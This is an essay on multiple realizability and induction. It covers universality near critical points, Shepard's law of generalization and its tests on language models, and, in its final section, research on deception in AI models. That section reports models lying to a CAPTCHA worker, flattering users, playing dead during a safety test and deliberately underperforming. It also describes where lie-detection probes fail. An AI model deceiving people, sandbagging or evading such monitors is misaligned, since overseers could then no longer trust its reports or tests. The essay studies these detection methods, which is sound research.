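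This answer is testable because it implies that the measured exponent should drift toward 0.326 as the temperature approaches critical. Without that prediction, it could excuse any result, since someone could always say that the experimenter wasn't close enough. The theory also makes a prediction about heat. A fluid or magnet near its critical point takes a great deal of heat to warm by one degree, and the effect is stronger below the critical temperature than above it. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* puts the ratio of the strength above to the strength below at 0.532. Experiments gave 0.536 for a mixture of liquids, 0.538 for a liquid and its vapor and 0.54 for a magnet, though other results range from 0.47 to 0.58.

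Each prediction about eyes needed its own reason, but here a single reason supports a set of exponents and ratios, including ones that nobody has measured yet. But they all describe behavior near the critical point, so a physicist still can't use the boiling of water to predict how brittle iron fluoride is.

### Is this multiple realization?

The philosopher of physics Robert Batterman argued in *Multiple Realizability and Universality* (2000) that this agreement is a case of multiple realization and that the renormalization group explains how it is possible. If he is right, physicists have answered, for one case, the question that Fodor didn't know how to think about.

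Batterman thinks the agreement between different materials needs a special sort of explanation. Suppose someone derived the critical exponent of xenon from the behavior of xenon atoms, and that of iron fluoride from the behavior of its atoms. Both derivations might be correct, but neither would explain why the exponents agree. To explain that, we need to know that changing the atoms would have made no difference. In *Universality and RG Explanations*, Batterman (2017) describes the agreement as a kind of stability under such changes and says that the stability itself has to be explained. He thinks many philosophers have misunderstood the question for this reason.

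Batterman's critics, including Reutlinger (2016) in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, say that the explanation works by finding something the materials share. Dimension, symmetry and the range of forces are all physical features, so a reductionist can go further and say that fluids and uniaxial magnets were never a heterogeneous kind. Anyone who accepts Shapiro's dilemma about corkscrews would say the same. On this reading, Kim can still claim that a mixed kind supports no laws, because the kind that obeys the law is not mixed.

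The reply is right that a physicist can often check whether a material belongs to the class without measuring β, for example by finding out whether its magnetism has a single axis. Belonging to the class therefore means more than having the right exponent. But the features that members share are very general. Bricks and soup also have three dimensions and short-range forces, and nobody would have expected that to make them alike. The shared features give us a reason for induction only once we know that the materials' other features don't affect the exponent.

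Symmetry is a further problem for the claim that the materials were alike all along. In the Ising model, "up" and "down" are mirror images, but dense and sparse regions of a real fluid are not. In Guggenheim's fluids, the average of the liquid and vapor densities rises as the fluid cools, whereas perfect symmetry would keep it constant. This asymmetry fades near the critical point, along with the other details. So the fluid's molecules do not have the symmetry that is supposed to make fluids and magnets one kind.

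Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks an explanation must show both that the systems share certain features and that their differences are irrelevant, but he also thinks physicists can explain the irrelevance from the bottom up. In a fluid, the energy needed to turn liquid into vapor falls to zero at the critical point, and the fluid becomes extremely easy to compress. Nothing then stops a bubble from growing, so there are bubbles of all sizes. In a magnet, patches of aligned atoms can grow in the same way because reversing a patch no longer takes too much energy. Both systems therefore lack a characteristic scale, and the renormalization group method relies on this lack.

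Batterman also objects that the fixed point requires infinitely large patches, which no real sample can contain. Franklin treats the infinity as an approximation. Real patches can grow only to the size of the sample, but that is enough for the power law to hold over the range experimenters measure. *Explaining universality* likewise argues that the key to the explanation need not involve infinite systems.

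Each side concedes points to the other. Franklin accepts that the renormalization group is the only mathematical framework that can predict how far the agreement extends, and he doesn't want to replace it with a molecular explanation. He admits that his account of the bubbles is qualitative, and he assumes rather than shows that the shared features can be explained in terms of molecules. Batterman and Collin Rice accepted in 2014 that the systems have features in common, but they denied that listing these features is an explanation until we know why they matter and the others don't.

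Both sides agree that measurements on fluids are good evidence about a uniaxial magnet, although the atoms and forces are different, and for induction this agreement matters more than the dispute. Kim could still say that each material has its own reduction, and Franklin's account of bubbles and patches fits that view. But Kim's argument from jade assumed that realizers with different structures would give us no reason to project from one to another, and here physics provides such a reason. If Kim replies that the realizers can't really be different because they obey a common law, he is using the law to decide what counts as different.

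### Ideal and real rigidity

Hartry Field's example of rigidity raises the same issue. Block answers on Kim's behalf that materials have ideal rigidity rather than realize it. By his test, a set of lower-level properties realizes higher-level ones when relations among the lower properties mirror and explain relations among the higher ones. The energies and momenta of molecules do this for the temperature and pressure of a gas. But when we explain how a glass disc's mass and shape affect its rolling, we apply the same mechanics to smaller pieces of glass and never reach a different set of properties that does the explaining. Block also admits that rigidity is a poor example of a higher-level property, since mechanics applies to objects of almost any size.

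By Block's test, the law at the critical point has realizers. Attractions between molecules and the growth of bubbles explain why a fluid's density difference depends on temperature as it does. In a magnet, the alignment of neighboring atoms explains the same dependence in its magnetization. These are different sets of properties, so Kim can't set the critical exponent aside as Block allows him to set rigidity aside.

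He could still use the other half of the answer, that the exact law concerns an ideal, here a system that looks exactly the same at every scale. Real fluids and magnets only approximate this ideal, and how closely they do so at a given temperature depends on the material, just as steel and glass discs roll alike but break under different loads. This is true, and it limits what a physicist can predict. She can expect the next uniaxial magnet to have an exponent near 0.326, but she needs to measure that magnet to learn how close to its critical temperature she has to go before she sees that exponent.

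## A law of generalization proposed for animals, people and machines

Measurements on fluids can predict the critical exponent of a magnet because the differences between their atoms stop mattering near the critical point. The psychologist Roger Shepard hoped for a comparable law in psychology, one that would hold for any creature that learns, whatever its brain is like. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed a law about how creatures extend what they have learned about one thing to other things like it. Suppose an animal tries an unfamiliar fruit and likes it. The more another fruit resembles the first, the more willing the animal will be to try it. According to the law, that willingness falls off in the same way for every creature:

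probability of generalizing = e^(−kd).

Here *d* is the distance between the two fruits in a "psychological space", where things that seem alike lie close together, and *k* determines how fast the probability falls with distance. If *k* is 1, each extra unit of distance multiplies the probability by 0.37, so it is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.05 at 3.

The animal makes an induction when it tries the second fruit. A psychologist who has tested only pigeons makes a different kind of induction when she expects people or Martians to show the same curve. Kim and Fodor disagree about the psychologist's kind.

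### How Shepard measured distance

*Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (2022) reports Shepard's view that earlier researchers failed to find a general rule because they plotted generalization against physical quantities, such as the wavelength of light. He instead worked out the distances between stimuli from the subjects' own responses.

In a typical experiment, a subject learns a different response to each of several stimuli and sometimes confuses them. Suppose someone looking at a green card answers "green" 60 percent of the time and "blue" 30 percent. Looking at a blue card, she answers "blue" 80 percent of the time and "green" 10 percent. Shepard's measure multiplies the two rates of confusion, divides by the two rates of correct answers and takes the square root:

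√((0.3 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.8)) = 0.25.

Multidimensional scaling then places each stimulus as a point in a space. The version Shepard used requires only that pairs with higher scores lie closer together, so it does not assume an exponential curve or any other particular curve. This ordering alone constrains the distances a good deal when there are many stimuli and few dimensions. For example, ten colors in a plane have 20 coordinates, which must fit the order of the distances between 45 pairs.

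Shepard plotted the scores against the distances for twelve sets of data. The data included responses to sizes, lightnesses, positions, consonants, vowels and Morse code signals, and pigeons' responses to different hues. All twelve curves were close to exponential.

He also found that differences along several dimensions combine in one of two ways. Suppose two stimuli differ by 0.6 on one dimension and 0.8 on another. If the observer perceives the dimensions as a single whole, as people do with the lightness and saturation of a color, the distance is the length of the straight line between the points, which is 1. If she perceives them separately, as with the size and tilt of a shape, the distance is the sum of the differences, which is 1.4. With *k* at 1, the probability of generalizing is 0.37 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

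### Why any learner might show this curve

Shepard argued that the curve follows from the problem a learner faces. He assumed that things with the same important consequence, such as being good to eat, form a connected region of the psychological space. An animal that has eaten one good fruit knows that this fruit lies in the region, but not how large the region is or where its edges are.

Suppose the fruits differ only in color, so that the region is a stretch of length *s* along a line. If the region is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line, the probability that a region containing the first fruit also contains a second fruit at distance *d* from it is 1 − d/s, or zero if *d* is greater than *s*. If an animal knew *s*, its willingness to generalize should therefore fall linearly as *d* increases, reaching zero at *d* = *s*.

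Now suppose the animal thinks that 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely lengths. For a fruit at a distance of 1, the three probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 3/4, and their average is 0.42. At a distance of 2 the average is 0.17, and at a distance of 3 it is 0.08. These are close to the exponential values of 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, although nothing exponential went into the calculation. With any other mixture of lengths, the curve also falls more steeply at first than later. It is exactly exponential if the animal's probability density for the length is k²s·e^(−ks), because then

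∫ k²s·e^(−ks) (1 − d/s) ds = e^(−kd),

where the integral runs over all lengths greater than *d*.

The assumption about connected regions can fail. A lottery ticket whose number is one away from the winning number is usually worth no more than any other losing ticket. Creatures also generalize in ways that don't depend on resemblance. *How do we generalize?* (2021) describes relational generalization, which relies on arbitrary associations. For example, an animal that has often heard a tone while seeing a light may also respond to the tone after it learns that the light means food. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths point out in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* that Shepard's original theory covered only generalization from one known stimulus to one new one.

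### Block's prediction about machines

Block chose Shepard's law as a "dramatic example" of a design property, which creatures share because selection, learning or design had to solve the same problem. He says a good engineer would build this curve into a creature, given some very simple assumptions about its needs and environment. He therefore expects the next evolved creature, and even an all-purpose artificial intelligence, to show it.

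Shepard's law is a better example than anxiety after random pains because it rests on a calculation of what a learner should do, not on an adaptive story. But this also makes the law unusual. Block notes that one can discover it by thought experiment, with little need for real experiments, and he denies that it is a model for all of experimental psychology.

Researchers still need experiments to find out whether a creature's environment fits the assumptions and whether the creature comes close to the best solution. Neither is certain for a machine. An engineer may train a neural network on a task in which useful properties don't form connected regions, or the network may perform its task well enough without following the ideal curve.

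### Tests on bees and people

Most tests have been on living creatures. In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* (2000), Ken Cheng reports that honeybees searching for food near a landmark followed the law for both distance from the landmark and direction to it. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, people made up names for unfamiliar objects. The probability that they gave two objects the same name declined exponentially as the objects became less alike.

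Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs, which vary in many more ways than the simple stimuli of earlier studies. They used 120 pictures each of animals, fruits and vegetables. An earlier group had collected 214,200 ratings of how similar two pictures were. Marjieh and colleagues added 390,819 ratings from 2,406 Americans, who judged how likely the animal in one picture was to have a made-up enzyme if the animal in the other had it, and likewise for fruits and vegetables. The researchers placed the pictures in a four-dimensional space and compared several curves. The table gives the proportion of the variation in scores each curve explained.

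| Question | Pictures | Exponential | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Animals | 0.854 | 0.784 | 0.854 |
| Similarity | Fruits | 0.575 | 0.441 | 0.563 |
| Similarity | Vegetables | 0.645 | 0.509 | 0.633 |
| Shared enzyme | Animals | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.521 |
| Shared enzyme | Fruits | 0.320 | 0.301 | 0.316 |
| Shared enzyme | Vegetables | 0.202 | 0.184 | 0.192 |

The exponential fit better than the straight line every time, but the quadratic fit almost as well as the exponential. All the quadratic curves fell steeply and then flattened, so the study is good evidence for the general shape and weaker evidence for the exact formula. On the enzyme question, which is closer to what the law is about, the exponential's advantage over the straight line was only about 0.02. Much of the unexplained variation is noise in the ratings, since people disagreed a lot about vegetables.

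On the enzyme question, the best-fitting exponential curve for vegetables also levels off at about 0.38, whereas Shepard's formula approaches zero. This may be due to how the researchers converted ratings into probabilities, or people may reasonably think that any two vegetables have something in common. The participants were all human, so the study extends the law to richer stimuli but not to new realizers.

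### Tests on neural networks and language models

A neural network would be a new realizer of the law, and psychologists connected the two early on. In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan showed how a network could carry out Shepard's theory. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* reports that a roughly exponential curve emerges in a model of human learning. But the curve follows from assumptions equivalent to a special case of Shepard's theory, so the result is a weak test of the law. A stronger test requires training a network without such assumptions and seeing which curve it learns.

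In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network, with only ten hidden dimensions, to judge which of several points on a circle was nearest to another. The circle had 50 points, and they repeated the training ten times. The similarity the network learned fell roughly linearly with distance until it reached zero. By Shepard's reasoning, a learner should generalize this way when it knows the size of the region that shares a property, but this network was comparing distances, not guessing which points belonged to such a region. The result shows that a network can learn a useful measure of similarity that isn't exponential, but it doesn't refute the law.

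They also tested three small open language models, with two to seven billion parameters, on questions of the form "A was born in 1550 and B in 1650. Who was born closer to 1700?" The models did worse as the third date moved further from the other two, and the researchers estimated that the models could compare dates reliably only within about 70 to 80 years. They describe the pattern as similar to exponential decay plus a constant amount of noise.

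This is weak evidence for the exponential part. Suppose similarity falls by a factor of e^(−0.02) for each year of difference, and the model picks each person with a probability proportional to similarity. For the two birth years in the example, it will then be right 88 percent of the time for any date after 1650, because the ratio of the two similarities never changes. If we add 0.05 to both similarities as noise, it will be right 81 percent of the time for 1700 and 53 percent for 1900, so the noise produces the decline. A similarity that fell linearly to the same constant would also produce a decline, and the researchers don't compare the exponential and linear forms in their main analysis. A model that subtracted the dates would always be right, so the test may reveal little about more capable models.

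Other recent work concerns the psychological space more than the curve. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 rated the similarity of colors and of consonants, multidimensional scaling of its ratings produced arrangements like those for people. But *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that language models generalize according to similarity between strings of text, which predicts their behavior better than similarity of meaning does. For example, many models have treated "good" and "bad" as close because the words occur in similar sentences. If this is right, a language model could follow Shepard's curve and still generalize very differently from a person, because different things would be close together in its space. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) assumes the exponential curve in its analysis of language models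 without testing it, and repeats the analysis with a bell-shaped curve.

The evidence about machines is therefore limited. To test the law directly, researchers would teach a model that one item has a new property and ask it about others. They would measure the distances between items separately and compare the exponential with rival curves, as Marjieh and colleagues did for people. Until someone does this for a range of models, Block's prediction about artificial intelligence rests mainly on Shepard's derivation.

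### Does the curve come from the way we measure distance?

Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, argues that the exponential form needs no theory of learning at all. He begins with the idea that a scale of perception should work equally well if we add a constant to it, just as we can measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit although the two scales put zero in different places. He expresses this as a condition on the curve *f*:

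f(x + a) = c × f(x),

where *c* depends on the shift *a* but not on the starting point *x*. The only falling curve that meets this condition is an exponential, because it alone loses the same fraction with each added unit. Frank shows that if differences on several dimensions combine like the sides of a right triangle, and no direction is special, the same reasoning can give the bell-shaped curve that psychologists often find in the exceptions to Shepard's law. He calls the other assumptions "superfluous" for explaining the general pattern.

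The mathematics is right, but the comparison with temperature doesn't justify the condition. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit relabels the same curve, which we can do with any curve. Frank's condition is much stronger because it requires the curve to keep its shape when we move along it. Psychological distance also has a natural zero, where two stimuli are identical. Only exponential curves meet the condition, so assuming it comes close to assuming the law.

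Frank's argument does point to a real danger, because any curve that falls steadily toward zero becomes exponential if we define distance as minus the logarithm of the probability. If psychologists chose their scales that way, the law would be true by definition, and finding it in a machine would be no surprise.

They can avoid this because the distances must also be consistent with one another. Suppose three tones are evenly spaced along a line, and the score for each neighboring pair is 0.5. The outer tones are twice as far apart as neighbors, so the exponential predicts a score of 0.25 for them. A straight line predicts 0, and a bell-shaped curve about 0.06. An experimenter can check which prediction is right. Shepard's procedure applies the same sort of check to many stimuli at once. Cheng took his scales for honeybees from theory, not from the curves he was testing.

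The check assumes that stimuli have places in a space, which is controversial. Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi say in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* that the law is "not straightforward to test", because experimenters can infer psychological distance only indirectly, and researchers dispute whether such a space exists even for pure tones. Amos Tversky argued that people's similarity judgments break the rules of distance. For example, people may judge a little-known country to be more like a famous one than the famous one is like it, though distance is the same in both directions. Shepard's formula multiplies the values for the two directions together, so it hides any such difference.

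### Kinds as a matter of degree

Block uses the law to argue that kinds are "relative and graded". They are relative because a kind can support predictions about one property and not another. Perceiving creatures may form a good kind for predicting how they generalize, but a poor one for predicting what they feel after losing a hand. Kinds are graded because they rest on similarity, which comes in degrees. The formula for jade already allows for both, since *r*, our credence in a common factor, can have any value from 0 to 1 and can differ for density, color and price.

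This undermines an assumption Fodor and Kim share, that the list of physical states that realize pain is not a kind at all. For Block, the list is as good a kind as pain for predicting any given property, so Fodor cannot say that pain is a kind and the list isn't. Kim also cannot infer from the list that pain isn't a kind, because if pain supports predictions about design properties across different realizers, the list does too. Restricting the claim to human pain doesn't solve Kim's problem, because human pain is also a better kind for some predictions than for others.

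Block infers that if reduction requires that something simply is or isn't a kind, there is no fact about whether psychology reduces to physics. He still thinks some laws of perception hold across evolved creatures with quite different physical mechanisms, and that Fodor and Putnam are right in that respect. But he doubts that there is a science of all possible perceivers, and thinks Kim is probably right about that.

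Even if everything is a kind to some degree, the word can still be informative, because Block's view distinguishes horses, which support a great many predictions about one another, from eyes, which support only a few.

### Deep learning and the study of the mind

Deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind most current AI, has made it more plausible that a machine could share psychological states with people. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) consider such networks the best candidates so far for artificial systems that realize human cognitive abilities, though they admit that nobody has conclusively shown this for any particular network. They distinguish two claims about the autonomy of psychology. Ontological autonomy means that psychological kinds are not identical to kinds of brain state. Methodological autonomy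 means that psychologists can and must study the mind without studying the brain or an artificial network that does the same job.

They argue that multiple realization supports only ontological autonomy. One can play chess with carved pieces, icons on a screen or coconuts in the sand, so no physical description defines a pawn. Someone who knows the rules can ignore what the pieces are made of. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching might notice that the eight pieces in the front row are the same size and shape, and guess correctly that they all move the same way. The clue is useless for coconuts of assorted sizes, but the rule she discovers holds for them too. Similarly, a psychologist might find a clue in the details of one realizer and use it to discover something that holds for others.

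McGrath and Russin argue that both sides of the debate make the same mistake. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks might only implement the rule-based processes that psychologists already described, in which case psychologists would learn nothing from studying them. McGrath and Russin reply that an implementation can be informative when the theory is incomplete. For example, researchers have reconstructed the grammatical structure of sentences from the internal states of language models, and studying how the models represent it could lead linguists to revise their theories. On the other side, Bechtel and Mundale showed in 1999 that neuroscience had helped psychologists understand vision, and concluded that mental states are not multiply realized. That doesn't follow either, because studying one realizer can be useful even if there are others.

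This argument about method is convincing, but the defense of ontological autonomy will not persuade Kim. It relies on Fodor's premise that no psychological kind is identical to a heterogeneous disjunction, which Kim and Block both question. A mechanism found in a language model is only a hypothesis about the human mind until someone tests it on people.

McGrath and Russin finally raise a stronger possibility, that psychologists cannot succeed without studying brains or networks. They draw on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson" of AI research: systems with more computing power and data have repeatedly overtaken systems built on people's ideas about thinking. If those ideas were too simple to build a mind from, they may also be too simple to explain one. McGrath and Russin call this speculative, and note that a simplified theory can explain an ability without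 being enough to reproduce it. Shepard's law, for example, which he derived without any facts about brains, describes fairly well how people and pigeons generalize, but it would not tell an engineer how to build a system that recognizes fruit.

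## Deception in animals, people and language models

Shepard derived his law from the problem that every learner faces. Nobody has derived a similar law for deceivers, so predictions about one deceiver have to rest on what others have done. AI researchers often make such predictions when they get a language model to lie in a test and infer how it will behave in use, or how later models will behave. They also describe the behavior with words first used for people, such as "lie" and "scheme", which lead readers to expect the models to act like human deceivers.

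### Playing dead

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They require only the victim to have beliefs, so that the definition applies to AI systems whether or not those systems literally have beliefs and goals. On this definition, deception is a functional kind that we identify by the result a system brings about.

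An animal, a person and a computer program can all meet the definition by playing dead. When a dog seizes an opossum, the opossum goes limp, sometimes for hours, and the dog often loses interest. This response is involuntary, like fainting. A wounded soldier, however, may lie still among corpses because he knows enemy troops will think he is dead. Park and colleagues also mention self-copying programs in an experiment on digital evolution, where a safety test removed variants that copied themselves too fast. Some programs evolved to play dead during the test, so the researchers mistook fast copiers for slow ones. Mutation and selection produced this behavior without the programs being aware of the test.

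Studying only the opossum would let us predict very little about the soldier, who doesn't drool and can get up and run if he sees the enemy checking the bodies. One prediction does cover all three cases. We should expect playing dead only while something dangerous is watching, because it helps only then. This prediction, like the one that mousetraps work better along a wall, depends on something outside the members of the kind. It is useful because it implies that good conduct during a test is weak evidence of good conduct afterwards, but we could have worked it out without studying any opossums.

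The category is almost as mixed within AI. Pluribus, a poker program, bluffed people into folding. GPT-4, a language model, claimed to be a person with a vision impairment to get a worker's help with a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out machines. Park and colleagues also include sycophancy, where a chatbot agrees with whatever its user thinks, and the repetition of common myths, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The fact that a model repeats the knuckle myth is almost no evidence about whether it would hide a plan.

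### Beliefs in other materials

Some readers object that deception requires an intention to mislead, and that AI systems have no intentions. Park and colleagues answer in an appendix with the argument from multiple realizability. Mammals, birds, amphibians and octopuses can all feel pain, they say, although their brains have very different structures. They add a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which electric circuits that do the same job gradually replace the neurons in your brain. It seems you would keep your beliefs and goals throughout. If so, beliefs don't require neurons, and an AI system with sufficiently complex abilities may have them.

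This argument supports the claim that AI systems can belong to the kind "believer", but it gives no reason to expect that what we learn about human believers will hold for them. Park and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say that, for reducing risk, what matters is whether AI systems behave in ways that we would call deceptive in a human. That may be enough for a regulator deciding whether a product harms people, but not for an engineer who has caught a model lying about its ability at mathematics and wants to know whether it will also lie about its goals.

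The appendix also mentions Fodor's stricter 1987 account of belief, on which a system has beliefs only if, among other things, the generalizations of common-sense psychology are largely true of it. This raises the same difficulty as Kim's Martians in pain, since a researcher would have to check how a model behaves before crediting it with beliefs.

Predictions about deception therefore need evidence of their own. That evidence differs for predictions across situations within a model, from one model to another, and from people to models.

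### From one lie to another

A language model computes each word of its answer in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights to examples of lies and honest answers. If a model's lies have some internal feature in common, a probe fitted to one sort of lie should also detect other sorts. The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. AUROC is 1 if the probe always scores lies higher, 0 if it always scores them lower, and 0.5 if it guesses at random.

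*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an encouraging result that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person and then had it state a simple fact, for example about blue whales. They fitted a probe to tell which instruction the model had received, using only activations from before the end of each statement so that the probe couldn't simply learn to recognize falsehoods. Its AUROC was still above 0.96 when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test.

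Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers the probe caught to 73.2 percent. Even so, the probe had generalized from facts about whales to insider trading.

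Other sorts of lies proved harder to detect. In late 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that vary in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. Earlier detectors did little better than guessing on many of them. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several kinds of probe on four of the collection's sets, using the model Mistral Small 3.1. The table compares the AUROC of the simplest probe, at the shallower of two depths, with that of a probe they fitted to half of each set and tested on the other half.

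| What the model lies about | Probe fitted to other data | Probe fitted to the same sort of lie |
|---|---|---|
| What it is, when told to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, after training to keep this secret | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question that could help someone do harm | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.94 |

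Averaged over all four sets and both depths, the probes fitted to other data scored between 0.41 and 0.48, while those fitted to the set itself scored 0.93. So lies of one sort usually differ from honest answers in a regular way, but the difference varies between sorts.

A score of 0.14 is worse than guessing but still informative, because reversing the probe's ranking would give 0.86. Developers train models not to help with hazardous tasks, so a model that denies knowing how to do one is behaving much as it was trained to. The probe may have ranked the denials as honest because they resembled ordinary good behavior.

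Natarajan and colleagues asked whether it would help to match each probe to a type of deception. They wrote instructions for 16 types, including bluffs, forgeries and white lies, and fitted a probe to each on the model Gemma 2 9B. Over ten sets of test data, the default probe averaged 0.689, and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each set raised the average to 0.797, but this overstates the method's performance, since they chose each probe after seeing the results. As a check, they chose the best probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half, where it came first again in 45 percent of the trials, compared with about 6 percent by chance.

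They also found that the 16 probes fell into four groups, with the scores within each group rising and falling together. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies behaved almost like one probe, while the probe for counterfeits was in a group of its own. So for induction, deception in this model seems to be more than one kind but fewer than 16. Woodward allowed for a similar result about fear if several brain systems turned out to realize it.

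### Probes that track something other than lies

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as themselves and then in character, for example as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Harry Potter wizard. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Several earlier probes separated the two sets of answers well. But only the false answers followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could have succeeded by recognizing that instruction. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the same character instruction.

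They also tested whether probes were tracking obedience. In one example, a user asks for the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets, so "(13)" is true but disobedient and "[11]" is false but obedient. The table gives the AUROC of four earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What researchers fitted the probe to | Answers after different instructions | Answers after the same character instruction | Obedience test |
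|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus questions with instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The four earlier probes in the table scored below 0.5 on the obedience test. They were trained on data in which lying went with disobedience, and they seem to have tracked the disobedience. The new probe did much better because von Klinski and colleagues included examples in which the false answer was the obedient one. The kind "whatever usually accompanies lying in the training data" is even less promising for induction than Mill's white horses.

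Varying the confounding factors doesn't guarantee that a probe will work. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' confound tests, but only 0.171 when both kinds of answers followed the same character instruction. The researchers infer that they have not yet found all the confounding factors.

### Whether the model believes otherwise

A false statement made in character might not be a lie. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false when it makes it. If a model plays a flat-earther so thoroughly that, for the moment, nothing in it represents the earth as round, its claim that the earth is flat is not a lie by this definition, and a probe for lies should not detect one. A user who comes to believe the claim is misled whether or not it was a lie. In Woodward's terms, the harm comes close to realization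 independence, the condition that an effect is the same however its cause is realized, while the probe's response depends on the realizer.

Cooney and colleagues suspected that many experiments had tested probes on cases that weren't lies. Researchers often build a "model organism", a model trained to have some hidden behavior and to deny it. Such a model may have learned to deny the behavior automatically, without representing the denial as false. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of these models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

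They therefore trained 13 model organisms that reason in writing before they answer, so that the reasoning shows what the model takes to be true. One believes that its user is a woman. When she asks for a French translation, it uses feminine endings, but when she asks whether it knows her gender, it reasons that it does and then says that it doesn't. The researchers scored lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the proportion of lies caught and the proportion of honest answers cleared. Three detectors that don't read the reasoning scored 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on the trained lies.

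A fourth detector, which read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues point out that this score partly reflects their test design, since they kept only models whose reasoning revealed the belief. A researcher who wants proof that a model believes something other than what it says needs a way to detect that belief, so she can study only lies that some method can already detect.

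### When transfer works

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results with more varied data and more complicated probes. They collected 163,016 conversations in 28 families and labeled each by whether it contained a knowing falsehood. A reader could recognize nearly all the falsehoods from the conversation or from common knowledge, as when a model misreports the result of a tool it has just used. They then tested the probes on lies that nobody could spot from the text, because the same words would be honest from one model and a lie from another.

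One test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models from Chinese companies are known to make false statements. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. In another test, eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, were asked whether they had a particular hidden goal. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that conceal a belief about the user's gender.

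The eighth model, which deliberately underperforms at mathematics, scored only 0.63. The researchers suspect that the model wasn't aware of its habit when they asked, because the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the habit. This explanation is plausible, and the test with the added example supports it. Without such a test, researchers could explain away any failure of the probe by saying that the model was unaware.

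These figures are hard to compare with those of Cooney and colleagues, because AUROC measures only ranking, while balanced accuracy also depends on where the researchers set the threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor could recognize from the model's written reasoning, which are the cases where the lying was most clearly deliberate. A much simpler method did about as well as one of their best probes. They asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared how strongly it leaned toward "yes" and "no". This gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The probe may therefore be picking up something that the model would come close to revealing if asked.

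### What success and failure tell us

If a probe transfers from one sort of lie to another, that is evidence that the two share a mechanism, and if it fails to transfer, that is evidence that they don't. The strength of the evidence depends on what else could have produced the result. Suppose the prior probability of a shared mechanism is 0.5. Suppose also that a probe transfers with a probability of only 0.5 if the mechanism is shared, because it may have picked up on some other feature, and 0.1 if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, a successful transfer should raise our credence in a shared mechanism from 0.5 to 0.83, and a failure should lower it to 0.36.

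Now suppose that the probe often tracks obedience and both sorts of lies happen to be disobedient. The probability of transfer if there were no shared mechanism might then be 0.4. A success would raise our credence in a shared mechanism only to 0.56, and a failure would lower it only to 0.45. Researchers have to rule out such confounds, as von Klinski and colleagues tried to do, before they can learn much from a transfer.

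A feature that instances of deception share also need not be what causes them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes experiments with probes on models' instructed and unprompted lies, and reports that what detects deception can differ from what controls it. Similarly, a smoke alarm detects both burning toast and burning curtains, but adjusting the alarm would not put out either fire.

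### Narrow training and broad misconduct

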